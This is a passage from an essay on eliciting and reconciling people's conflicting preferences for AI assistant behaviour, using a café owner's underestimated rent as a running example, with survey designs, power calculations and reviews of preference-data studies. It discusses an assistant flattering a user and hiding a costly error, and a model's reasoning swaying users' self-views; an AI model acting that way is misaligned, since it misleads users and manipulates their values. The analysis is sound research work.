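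Some researchers want software to do part of the work of reaching reflective equilibrium. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) notes that Beisbart built a formal model of the process in 2021 from logic and optimization, and that Dellsén later added chance. The paper proposes its own version, which uses algorithms that run on language models, and links greater coherence to greater accuracy. A model could work through far more cases than the café owner could, but the result would be the model's equilibrium until she had examined it and agreed.

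Brophy thinks that training a model on a constitution resembles reflective equilibrium, but that principles and judgments are not each revised in light of the other, because developers treat the principles as fixed. The principles are less fixed now that OpenAI has used people's rankings of replies to revise its Model Spec. But the participants could not reconsider their rankings in light of the new principles.

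### Different answers for different decisions

A developer might not need one policy for every conflict:

1. General answers are more useful for rare or grave matters, where few users have relevant experience and a mistake can be very costly.
2. Near answers are more useful for tone and format, where users can see at once what suits them and easily undo a bad choice.
3. So developers should base rules on rare or grave matters on general answers, and base tone and format on near answers.

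The earlier calculation about dangerous prompts supports the first premise, because a developer who can learn almost nothing about safety from choices between replies has to ask about it directly. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues support a claim close to the second premise. They accept that a system can learn from ratings within narrow tasks, such as planning a trip or solving maths homework, because people doing those tasks usually know how to weigh qualities such as correctness and brevity against each other. But they doubt that what the system learns there will generalize to other contexts.

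People may judge a rule differently from a single act that follows it, which is another reason to treat rules separately. In *The Alignment Target Problem* (Chen and Xie, 2026), 1,002 American adults each read one of four versions of a story about a runaway train with four miners on board. All four will die unless someone diverts the train onto a side track, where it will kill one other miner.

| Whose decision participants judged | Said the train should be diverted |
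|---|---|
| A repairman | 73.1% |
| A repair robot | 78.7% |
| A repair robot that the company's engineers had programmed | 68.3% |
| The engineers who program the robot | 65.3% |

Support was 13.4 percentage points lower for programming the robot to divert the train than for the robot diverting it. Chen and Xie suggest that people may accept a tragic exception but not want to make it a standing policy. But support was already 10.4 points lower when participants still judged the robot's single act but read that engineers had programmed it. Perhaps the word "programmed" was enough to make them think of a policy. They may also have disliked engineers handing such a decision to a machine, the other explanation Chen and Xie consider. The engineers' result was not clearly different from the repairman's.

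If people do judge policies more strictly than single replies, training a model on verdicts about single replies is a problem. The café owner who picks the praise is judging one reply to one plan. A developer who trains on her choice makes the model more likely to give similar praise to thousands of other people, and she was not asked whether it should.

Someone also has to decide which matters are grave and which are matters of tone. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (2025) compares this kind of work to a judge's. Judges and AI systems both have to apply broad principles to situations nobody foresaw, and to weigh principles that conflict. But a developer has a commercial interest that we try to keep judges free of. If users give flattering answers higher ratings, the developer has a reason to classify flattery as a matter of tone.

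Candour can be a serious matter or a question of tone. Whether the assistant mentions the rent is serious, since the café owner could lose her savings, but how it words the criticism is a question of tone. It seems sensible for the assistant to follow the general answer by telling her about the problem, and to follow her own choices about how gently to do so.

But a reply can be so gentle that the user doesn't learn what the problem is. "You may want to revisit some of your costs" is softer than "Your rent estimate is £800 a month too low", but it leaves out which cost is wrong and by how much. A developer could test for this by checking whether users who have read a reply can say what is wrong with the plan and roughly how serious it is. If they can't, the softer wording has removed the criticism. Someone would still have to decide which problems users must be able to report, but the test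 would make it harder to change the standard without anyone noticing.

### Giving no answer special authority

Bernheim and Rangel developed a rule for people who don't want to draw such lines. They call any feature of a situation that affects a choice, but should not matter to someone making the decision on the person's behalf, an "ancillary condition". The time at which people choose and the way the options are presented are examples, and "frame" is a simpler word for them. The argument for the rule is this:

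1. Every frame shows what the person would choose, and her choices alone can't tell us which frame to trust.
2. If she chooses differently in different frames, any ranking of those options would overrule at least one of her choices.
3. So we should say that she is better off with x than with y only if she never chooses y when x is available, in any frame.

In symbols, let C(X, d) be what she is willing to choose from a set of options X in frame d. Then

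x is better than y if y is not in C(X, d), for every d and every X that contains both x and y

Bernheim and Rangel prove that this rule never ranks a person's choice below another option that was available at the time, and that no other rule with this property can rank more pairs of options.

Suppose that on Friday evening the café owner will get one of four replies to her plan: tactful criticism, blunt criticism, detailed praise, or generic encouragement. We ask her to rank them in three frames and assume she always chooses the available reply she ranks highest.

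| Reply | A month ahead | Friday morning, after listing her aims for the café | Friday evening, with the replies on her screen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tactful criticism | 1st | 2nd | 2nd |
| Blunt criticism | 2nd | 1st | 4th |
| Detailed praise | 3rd | 3rd | 1st |
| Generic encouragement | 4th | 4th | 3rd |

The rule ranks only two of the six possible pairs. It puts tactful criticism and detailed praise above generic encouragement because she prefers both to it in every frame. It doesn't rank tactful criticism against detailed praise, which is the comparison the developer most needs, or even blunt criticism against generic encouragement. Adding frames can't increase the number of ranked pairs and may reduce it, because her preference would have to hold in the new frames as well as the existing ones.

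Asking the café owner which of her choices to respect wouldn't help either. As Bernheim and Rangel point out about choices over time, she would have to decide that before Friday evening, so her answer would be another choice made from a distance. It couldn't be used to settle whether such choices deserve more weight.

To let the rule rank more pairs, they allow an analyst to exclude frames in which the person misunderstood her options. Suppose that on Friday evening the café owner mistook the praise for a full assessment of her plan. Without that frame, the rule ranks five of the six pairs. It places both kinds of criticism above both kinds of encouragement, and leaves only tactful and blunt criticism unranked against each other. Nearly all of these rankings depend on excluding the evening, so a developer who excludes it needs evidence that she was confused, not just a low opinion of her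 choice.

The rule also doesn't cover every kind of conflict in this debate. Bernheim and Rangel suggest treating a condition as a frame if it concerns the act of choosing, and as part of the option if it concerns only the experience of what is chosen. Criticism of a user's own plan hurts her in a way that criticism of a stranger's plan doesn't, so these are different options, and she can choose differently for each without contradicting herself. A rule for everyone and a setting on her own phone are also different options, so she can choose differently for those too.

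A similar cautious rule in AI research has an even clearer weakness. Kanwal and Tran describe a criterion from Carroll and colleagues that lets a system act only if the result is at least as good as doing nothing by every preference the person might come to have. Doing nothing always meets this criterion, so a system that followed it would often do nothing. If the café owner's assistant did nothing, it would not mention the rent, and she could lose her savings.

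### Is there a true preference underneath?

Many economists hope to resolve such conflicts by working out what a person would choose if she reasoned perfectly. Infante and colleagues call this preference purification and argue that it assumes an "inner rational agent", a perfect reasoner trapped inside a shell of human psychology. Under this assumption, the café owner has a true preference between candour and praise, and vanity or fatigue distorts it.

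They doubt that any such preference has to exist. In one experiment they cite, students who had just received a coffee mug wanted a median of $7.12 to give it up, while others choosing between a mug and money valued it at $3.12. The prices are hard to reconcile, but we can't tell from that which one is wrong.

They also imagine a man called Joe who chooses either cake or fruit in a cafeteria, depending on which is displayed more prominently. They give him the intelligence of Einstein, the self-control of Gandhi and a vast memory, but leave his feelings as they are. He now knows everything about the health benefits of fruit and the pleasure of cake. Reasoning may still not settle how he should weigh health against pleasure, and if it doesn't, he makes no error by taking whichever food is more prominent.

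In the candour example, if the café owner had perfect information, she would already know that her rent estimate was too low and wouldn't need an assistant to tell her. What she would then want to read is a poor guide to what the real owner needs. We would have to ask what the perfectly informed owner would want for her less informed self, and she might still be torn between sparing her feelings and protecting her savings.

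*The Econ within or the Econ above* defends purification without assuming an inner agent. It replaces procedural rationality, which concerns how people reason, with structural rationality, which concerns how well their attitudes fit together. This makes the idea less mysterious, but the developer still can't use it to choose between the café owner's answers, because she would be consistent whether she always wanted candour or always wanted praise.

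Infante and colleagues accept that some choices are plainly mistakes, such as paying more for exactly the same electricity. Her rent estimate is the same kind of mistake, because the landlord's price doesn't depend on how she frames it. An assistant can therefore tell her it is wrong without claiming that her wish for praise is also a mistake.

### Preferences as evidence

If people have no single true preference, preferences may be the wrong thing to aim at, as Zhi-Xuan and colleagues conclude. They argue that what people want changes with context, experience and the people around them, and that some changes, such as adapting to an oppressive or addictive environment, don't make the new preference any better informed than the old one. In their view, an AI assistant should meet standards for a good assistant that the people it affects have negotiated and agreed on. It would use each person's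 preferences to work out how to help, but satisfying them would not be its final goal.

On this view, ratings of replies are evidence about the standard. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues observe that the people who produce preference data often judge whether a reply is helpful, harmless or true, as instructed, rather than report their own wishes. They contrast this with a hypothetical case in which a developer asks users whether they would enjoy a model that writes copyrighted stories. If most say yes, the developer learns what would please them, but not whether the model ought to do it.

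This removes part of the café owner's conflict. She can say that a good assistant would have told her about the rent, which is a judgment about the assistant's job, and also that she would rather read the praise, which is a report of what she feels like tonight. The two statements are consistent, just as someone can think that a good dentist would drill and still not want the drill.

It is hard to say what the standard requires. According to Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, a good assistant respects a person's values, which can take priority over her immediate requests, and helps her make an informed choice without pretending to know which option is best. That seems to require telling her about the rent and leaving the decision about the café to her. It's less clear what the assistant should do if she says, "I know there are problems, but please don't list them tonight." Society would have to work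 out such details, and people would have to express their views in general discussions or in judgments about particular cases. We would therefore still have to choose between near and distant answers, although people would be answering a better question.

Kanwal and Tran go further and treat the assistant as one of the causes of what people want. They propose five limits on its influence. An assistant should:

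- avoid setting people's immediate wants against their longer-term commitments and values
- act in ways that people will still endorse later
- not change people's preferences too much or too fast
- not make them more mistaken about facts that shape what they want
- keep their options open when it is unsure what they want

Asking what people will endorse later gives authority to the café owner after she has lived with the consequences. If the rent ruins her, she will probably wish the assistant had spoken up. But after a year of praise, she might come to expect it and resent anything else, and she might then endorse the assistant that flattered her. The limit on changing preferences is supposed to prevent this.

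The limit on factual error is weaker than it sounds. It requires that, on average,

error after the conversation ≤ error before it

Suppose the true rent is £2,000 a month and the café owner has written £1,200, an error of £800. If the assistant praises her plan and she keeps her figure, the error is still £800 and the assistant hasn't broken the framework's rule. It would break the rule only if it made her error larger, for example if its praise made her so confident that she cut the figure to £1,000. Kanwal and Tran say that a system may also correct such errors when it has reliable evidence, but their formal condition doesn't require it. A developer who wanted candour from this framework would have to add a duty to correct serious mistakes that the user can still do something about.

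The limit on changing preferences depends on a comparison with what would have happened otherwise, and Kanwal and Tran leave the choice of comparison open. If we compare the assistant with no assistant, criticism that makes the café owner rethink her plan counts as influence and silence doesn't. Kanwal and Tran suggest that a human tutor might be the right comparison in education. If we likewise compare the café owner's assistant with a competent human adviser, who would have mentioned the rent, then the assistant that says nothing is the one that influences her.

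## How to ask so that the difference shows

Before a developer decides which of the café owner's answers to follow, somebody should check that she holds both views. People answer survey questions about things they have never considered, so two offhand answers can differ even when the person's wants don't conflict.

### Answers with no opinion behind them

In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse reported that when people answered the same political questions at different times, their answers were often only weakly related. Many seemed to have no opinion to report. Researchers call an answer given without an opinion a non-attitude. People may give one to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. Offering an "I don't know" option can change a survey's results a great deal.

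Other people have relevant thoughts but haven't reached a verdict. In 1995 the psychologist Paul Slovic described how they construct a preference while answering, from whatever considerations seem relevant at the time. Such constructed preferences can be unstable. In a toy model, the café owner has ten thoughts about candour, six for and four against. Whenever someone asks, three of them come to mind at random and the majority decides her answer. She asks for candour 67% of the time, and two researchers who ask her independently have a 44% chance of recording opposite answers, although she hasn't changed her mind about anything. If the question mentions her lease, and this always brings one thought in favour to mind, she asks for candour 83% of the time.

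*Position* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) applies this research to preference data, sorting people's ratings of AI replies and prompts into four types.

| Type of answer | Example from their data | Typical sign | What to do with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | Scores of 10, 50 and 100 for the same friendly reply to "Hello" | Changes when the question is repeated | Leave it out or give it less weight |
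| Constructed preference | Scores of 87 and 54 for the same neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model | Changes with wording and context | Ask more carefully |
| Measurement artifact | A score of 91 for a reply that only repeated the user's message | Makes no sense given the content | Fix the task or screen the raters |
| Genuine preference | Scores of 63 and 85 for a reply agreeing with a political opinion (real but unsettled) | Mostly survives repetition and rewording | Train on it |

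To tell the types apart, a researcher can repeat a question, reword it without changing its meaning, reverse the order of the options, or check whether someone's answers to related questions fit together. None of these tests detects a person who misreads the question the same way every time. For example, two raters can each answer consistently even if one takes "helpful" to mean informative and the other takes it to mean comforting.

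### Repeating and rewording

In the PRISM data, Ghafouri and colleagues found 44 cases in which a person had rated exactly the same reply to the same message more than once, with scores at least 15 points apart out of 100. They classified 25 of these as non-attitudes and 14 as constructed preferences.

We can't infer from this how common non-attitudes are, because the 44 cases were chosen for being inconsistent. The researchers also relied heavily on their own judgment of whether anyone could care about the exchange, so, unsurprisingly, they classified every unstable rating of a greeting as a non-attitude. And PRISM participants often rated several replies side by side, so someone may reasonably have given a greeting a lower score when a warmer one was next to it.

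One test of rewording used PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people rated how harmful various prompts were. Three pairs of prompts seemed to make the same request in different words. In 16.7% of cases, a person's ratings of the two versions differed by more than 30 points. One person gave 100 to a request for ways to override a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to the reworded version. But the reworded version scored 15 points lower on average, so raters may have seen a real difference between the two.

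According to Ghafouri and colleagues, removing the less consistent raters flips the majority verdict on whether a prompt is harmful for 18.6% of prompts and shifts average ratings by 13.2 points. If so, inconsistency doesn't simply average out, because the less consistent raters are also more permissive.

The paper's details support a smaller effect than its headline figures suggest. The 13.2 points are the gap between the more and less consistent halves of the raters, so removing one half would move the overall average by only about 6.6. The appendix reports that 17 verdicts flipped when only the consistent half counted and 11 when only the inconsistent half did. Seventeen is 18.6% of about 91 prompts, while the combined 28 is 18.6% of about 150. The headline 18.6% may therefore combine both comparisons, in which case removing the inconsistent raters flipped about 11% of verdicts. Removing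 a random half of the raters would also have flipped some verdicts, and the paper doesn't estimate how many.

The measure of inconsistency is also questionable. It compares how much a person's ratings vary within a theme, such as self-harm, with how much they vary across random sets of prompts. Someone who reads one self-harm prompt as a plea for help and another as a request for instructions will rate them very differently and look inconsistent, while someone who gives 95 to everything on the theme will look consistent. That alone could make consistent raters seem stricter. The result shows that the choice of raters matters, but not that the excluded raters had no preferences.

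Ghafouri and colleagues answer several objections to their general argument. One is that people were just inattentive. They reply that inconsistency persists among raters who pass attention checks. Another is that better statistical models could absorb the noise. They accept that someone who picks the same reply in 75% of contexts has a weak preference worth learning from, but argue that such models don't distinguish this person from someone with no preference. A third is the cost of repeating items. In their example of 10,000 ratings at $0.50 each, repeating 5% of the items adds only $250 to a $5,000 budget. They leave open whether filtering out inconsistent answers produces a better model.

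The paper also applies the idea to constitutions, since people may endorse abstract principles that they have never seriously considered. One test is to ask some people whether "AI should be honest" and others whether "AI should not deceive users", which the paper calls logically equivalent. But many people would hesitate to call an assistant honest if it kept quiet about the café owner's rent, even if it hadn't deceived her. A rewording test works only if the researcher is right that the two versions mean the same thing. Repeating a question in the same words avoids this problem.

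### Asking again after some weeks

In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked people to choose which of two imaginary patients should get a kidney. The patients differed in features such as their number of children and years on the waiting list. The researchers analyzed answers from 404 people who completed three to five sessions within about two weeks. Each session had 60 choices, six of which appeared twice in every session, with the layout shuffled so that people wouldn't recognize them. *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (2024) used a similar method with groups of 30 and 82 people.

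People departed from their own most common answer 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the case, and more often when the case involved more trade-offs. Someone who flipped a coin for each of six to ten repetitions would depart from their most common answer about 34% to 38% of the time, so the rate for the hardest cases was more than half the rate expected from chance.

Some participants relied on fewer features over time, while others changed without any clear pattern. Keswani and colleagues argue that an AI system should follow changes that come from reflection and ignore those that come from fatigue. It is hard to tell which caused a change by looking only at people's choices. A person who stops considering a patient's drinking may have decided that it is irrelevant, or may be tired of reading the list. Asking people why they changed an answer would help, although they may invent a reason.

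A retest is especially useful for comparing near and distant answers. Researchers could ask everyone one version of a question and invite them back three weeks later. A random half would get the same version again, and the rest would get a version with one thing changed, such as being asked as users instead of as citizens. If 20% of the first group and 26% of the second changed their answers substantially, only 6 percentage points would be due to the change of question. Without the first group, researchers would have attributed all 26 points to it.

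The same design would show whether the café owner's conflict is real. If she asks for candour as a citizen and praise as a user, and gives the same answers a month later, she has two stable preferences that the developer has to reconcile.

### Changing one thing at a time

Researchers can separate the causes of a difference by independently varying the date, the generality of the question and the respondent's role. With two values for each, there are eight versions, and a computer assigns each person to one at random. The table shows the four combinations of generality and role, each of which can refer to today or to ten years from now.

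| | Citizen | User |
|---|---|---|
| Principle | How should everyone's assistant respond when it finds a serious problem in a person's plans? | How should your own assistant respond when it finds a serious problem in your plans? |
| Case | A woman is about to sign a lease for a café. Her rent estimate is £800 a month too low. How should everyone's assistant respond in a case like this? | You are about to sign a lease for a café. Your rent estimate is £800 a month too low. How should your own assistant respond? |

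People answer on a scale from 0 (only encourage) to 100 (point out the problem plainly). Every version describes the same system, so that the date doesn't change what kind of assistant people imagine. For example, the system might find nine out of ten serious errors in a business plan and raise one false alarm in every twenty plans.

The café is only one case, and a widow's question might get a very different answer, so researchers should draw from a set of perhaps 20 cases. The user in the table also only imagines having a stake. A stronger version of this design would recruit people who are working on a plan of their own and ask them about it.

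The analysis uses a regression, a formula that splits the ratings into the contributions of each factor:

rating = b₀ + b₁T + b₂P + b₃C + b₄TP + b₅TC + b₆PC + b₇TPC + error

T is +½ for ten years from now and −½ for today, P is +½ for a principle and −½ for a case, and C is +½ for a citizen and −½ for a user. With this coding, b₁ is the average effect of moving the date when the other factors stay the same, and b₂ and b₃ are the average effects of generality and role. The product terms measure interactions, where the effect of one factor depends on another.

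The following average ratings are invented.

| Version | Today | In ten years |
|---|---|---|
| User, case | 49 | 51 |
| User, principle | 61 | 63 |
| Citizen, case | 65 | 67 |
| Citizen, principle | 69 | 71 |

Researchers who compared only a pollster's question (citizen, principle, ten years) with an evening's use (user, case, today) would find a gap of 22 points and might attribute it to psychological distance. Comparing all eight versions shows that the date accounts for 2 points, generality for 8 and role for 12.

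Asking about a principle instead of a specific case adds 12 points to users' ratings but only 4 to citizens', so the interaction between generality and role, b₆, is −8. Perhaps a specific case reminds users how unpleasant criticism is, while citizens, who are making a rule for everyone, don't think about that.

Testing whether the date affects users and citizens differently could help to decide between theories. Under present bias, the date should matter mainly for users, because they get the pleasure of praise at once. Construal level theory gives no obvious reason for the effect to disappear among citizens. Researchers could also measure, some weeks beforehand, how much each person values honesty, and add that score and its product with T to the regression. This could reveal opposite shifts that cancel out in the average.

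### How many people it takes

To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of size d between two groups at the usual level of statistical significance, a study needs about

people per group = 15.7 / d²

A study comparing two groups needs about 390 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting an effect of d = 0.2 at the two-sided 5% significance level. For d = 0.08, the effect of time on abstraction in the multi-lab replication, it needs about 2,450 per group. If individual ratings of candour have a standard deviation of 25 points, these effects are differences of 5 points and 2 points between the group averages.

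In the design with eight versions, everyone counts towards all three average effects, because half the participants get each date, half get each level of generality and half get each role. A total of 4,900 people, or about 610 per version, would therefore be enough to detect an effect of 0.08 for any of the three. Detecting an interaction takes four times as many people as detecting an average effect of the same size, so an interaction of 0.08 would require about 19,600. The invented interaction of 8 points is 0.32, so detecting it would require only about 1,230.

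Calderon and colleagues had roughly 2,930 people in each of their experiments, which gave them an 80% chance of detecting a d of 0.11. Even their experiment on time was too small to detect 0.08 reliably. A developer should therefore first work out the smallest difference that would change a decision. If a shift of 2 points on the candour scale wouldn't change how anyone trains the assistant, it isn't worth recruiting 4,900 people to detect it.

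Non-attitudes make a difference between versions harder to detect. If 30% of participants answer at random whichever version they see, a true effect of 0.2 appears as about 0.14, and the number of people needed per group doubles to about 800.

Asking the same people both versions requires fewer participants. If their two answers correlate at 0.6, about 980 people are enough to detect an effect of 0.08. But people who notice that only the date has changed may repeat their first answer to look consistent, which is another reason to leave some weeks between the two versions.

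### Controls

If changing the date has no effect, this may be because participants never thought about it. Before using their descriptions of similar and dissimilar people, Calderon and colleagues had 300 other people rate how distant the person described felt, and found a very large difference (d = 3.15). Researchers running a survey on AI could test their wording the same way. They could also ask the main participants afterward what date the question mentioned and how capable an assistant they had pictured. If the ten-year group pictured a more capable assistant than the others did, the description failed to hold the system constant.

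The two ends of the scale should sound equally pleasant. "Points out problems" will probably seem harsher than "encourages". To find two phrases that match, researchers can ask a separate group to rate the pleasantness of several wordings, such as "helps you see what could go wrong".

A "no opinion" option removes some non-attitudes, but more people may choose it when the question is about AI ten years from now. Those who still give a rating would then be more opinionated than those who rate today's assistant, and the two groups would no longer be comparable. One solution is to ask everyone for a rating and then ask whether it was a real opinion or a guess. Researchers can then analyse the ratings with and without the guesses.

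It would also help to measure how users feel about an assistant after using it for a while. *A Scale For Value Alignment In Human-AI Interaction* (Hegemann, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) presents a 13-item questionnaire, with a six-item short form, about whether a system understands what matters to the user and acts on it. In the paper's opening example, an assistant refuses a student's request for more time because the professor has always refused such requests. The student has a family emergency, and the professor would have made an exception, which a record of past choices would not show.

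The questionnaire measures only what users perceive, so a flattering assistant might score well on it. Researchers would need to combine it with a measure that flattery affects less, such as whether users can name the main weakness in their plan. Its developers also tested it on 607 people who judged described scenarios, not systems they had used for weeks.

### Showing people their own conflicts

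The methods so far only measure a conflict. A researcher could also show the café owner both of her answers and ask what she makes of them. She might change one, add an exception to her principle, explain that she wants both because the questions differ, or admit that she has no real opinion.

The closest trial showed people an AI system's description of their values rather than their own conflicting answers. In *AI Phenomenology for Understanding Human-AI Experiences Across Eras* (Yun, Taranova and colleagues, 2026), people chatted for a month with a chatbot called Day. Twenty of them then saw two charts of their values, one based on a standard questionnaire and one that a language model had inferred from the chats. Five preferred the model's version.

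Some had good reasons. One participant realized that she had misread survey questions, and another said that she always picked a middle answer because that was normal in Korea. But others found the model's written reasoning so persuasive that they immediately changed their view of themselves, and several noticed that they were deferring to it. Yun and colleagues worry that an AI system could talk people into values they don't hold.

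It would be safer to show the café owner only her own words, in random order and without calling either answer a mistake. A comparison group should just answer the two questions again, because some people will change their answers anyway. The researchers could then look for an unfamiliar case in which her new principle fails. Brophy compares this part of reflective equilibrium to red teaming, in which testers deliberately look for inputs that make a model misbehave. The researchers should also return some weeks later to see whether the revisions have lasted.

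### Arguing about cases

People who disagree about a rule may want different outcomes, or they may want the same outcomes and disagree only about the wording. Someone who votes against "Assistants should tell people unwelcome truths" may be thinking of the widow and agree with everyone else about the café.

In *PolicyCraft* (2024), Kuo, Chen and colleagues built a website that separates the two kinds of disagreement. Members of a group first vote on whether to allow or forbid something in a specific case, whatever the current rules say, and give their reasons. They attach cases to a proposed rule to illustrate it or to expose a flaw. If they agree about a case but the rule gives the wrong result, they edit the rule. If they disagree about the case itself, they discuss that first.

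The team tested the site in two university classes whose students had to write rules for using generative AI in their coursework. In each class, a random half of the students used the full site for three days and the rest used a version with rules and discussion but no special features for cases. A rule had majority support if its votes in favour exceeded its votes against by more than half the number of participants.

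| | Students | Rules proposed | Rules with majority support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class 1, with cases | 20 | 19 | 14 (74%) |
| Class 1, without cases | 22 | 31 | 7 (23%) |
| Class 2, with cases | 12 | 11 | 8 (73%) |
| Class 2, without cases | 14 | 19 | 7 (37%) |

Students with the full site were also more united in their votes and found it easier to understand why others disagreed. They were more likely to write or edit a rule because of a case someone else had shared (32% of the time, compared with 19%).

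In the second class, though, the two groups produced almost the same number of popular rules, and the percentages differ mainly because the group without cases proposed more unpopular ones. Students within a group influenced one another, so the study is closer to two comparisons than to 68. Only the full site had AI assistants that suggested cases and wording, so Kuo and colleagues can't tell how much of the benefit came from the cases themselves. Instructors and outside raters found the rules from the full site clearer and more nuanced, but also longer and perhaps too comprehensive to use as they were.

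Even when a group agrees on a rule, annotators have some freedom in interpreting it. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* reports that they often use this freedom arbitrarily. A developer could attach the group's cases to the rule and check whether new annotators judge them the same way the group did.

### The moral graph

*What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman, 2024) aims for a description of values that is more specific than a slogan but more general than a verdict on one case. It defines a value as a set of things that a person pays attention to when making a choice and cares about for their own sake. By this definition, "honesty" covers several values. One person who wants to be honest pays attention to the strength of the evidence, another to how the listener might misunderstand, and another to whether the words feel true to who they are.

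Their method works as follows:

1. A participant picks a difficult message to a chatbot, such as one from a parent whose son won't do his homework.
2. A language model interviews the participant about what the chatbot should consider when it replies. If the participant offers a slogan, the interviewer asks about real choices they have made.
3. The model summarizes the answers on a "values card", which the participant can edit.
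4. Participants read short stories about someone who moves from one value to another in a given context, and say whether that person became wiser.
5. If most say yes, the software draws an arrow from the first value to the second. The values and arrows together form the moral graph.

To find the leading value in each context, the team used PageRank, Google's algorithm for ranking web pages, which passes support along the arrows from each value to those judged wiser. If people judge "help her see what could sink the plan" wiser than "build her confidence", and "help her decide for herself" wiser still, the last value gains support from both judgments.

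In a trial with 500 Americans, this process produced 85 values and 100 arrows in sessions of about 15 minutes. About 89% of participants felt well represented, and 89% thought their value had ended up in a fair position. On questions about trust and representation, the process also scored higher than a repeat of the Polis exercise. One of the messages came from a Christian girl considering an abortion. As more people took part, the top value became the one mentioned most often by women with experience of that decision, although their votes had no extra weight.

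But the stories could have produced much of the agreement. A language model wrote them to make the move from one value to the other look like a gain in wisdom, and Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that a convincing story might sway people. Giving half the participants a story that runs in the opposite direction would show how much the stories sway them. If most people in both groups said "wiser", the arrow would not show which value people consider wiser.

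Participants endorsed values from a different message about as often as values from their own (38.3% and 38.2%). The paper takes this as evidence that the values apply to new situations, but it could also mean that they are too broad to distinguish one situation from another, which was the complaint about slogans.

To use the graph in training, a developer would identify the context of each message in a conversation, look up the leading value for that context, and reward replies that follow it. The context can change midway, for instance if the café owner starts to panic about money. When the paper appeared, the researchers were still training a model on a larger graph and didn't know whether users would like the model. They also leave some conflicts unresolved. If people judge A wiser than B, B wiser than C and C wiser than A, the graph has no winner. For such cases, they suggest either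 a vote or separate models for different people.

### From results to decisions

What a developer should do depends on which differences appear and who bears the cost of the behaviour in question.

| Result | What a developer might do |
|---|---|
| Answers change as much on a plain retest as when the question changes | Don't train on them. Ask about more concrete cases, or choose a default for other reasons and say so |
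| All versions get the same answer | Use whichever question is cheapest to ask |
| Only the date matters | Check which system people pictured. If it was the same one, treat the answer as provisional and ask again later |
| Principles and cases get different answers | Have people discuss the cases and write exceptions into the principle |
| Citizens and users differ, and other people bear the cost | Set a rule for everyone |
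| Citizens and users differ, and only the user bears the cost | Offer a setting, with the citizens' answer as the default |
| People disagree with one another, but each gives stable answers | Offer a setting if the matter is private, and hold a vote or negotiate if it isn't |

In the invented ratings, the largest difference is between citizens and users. An assistant's candour about a business plan mostly affects the plan's author, so a setting would be reasonable, at least for how gently the assistant criticises.

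A developer who offers a setting still has to choose between near and distant answers, because the setting's position in the product affects which it collects. Users choosing from a menu when they first install the assistant give a general answer about the future, while those pressing a button beneath a critical reply respond while the criticism still stings. A developer could offer both and see how people use them. If many of those who chose candour at the start press the button for gentler replies after reading criticism, but most of them switch back the next morning, the developer could make the gentler setting expire overnight. The café owner would then get gentler replies for the evening and still hear about the rent before she signs the lease.
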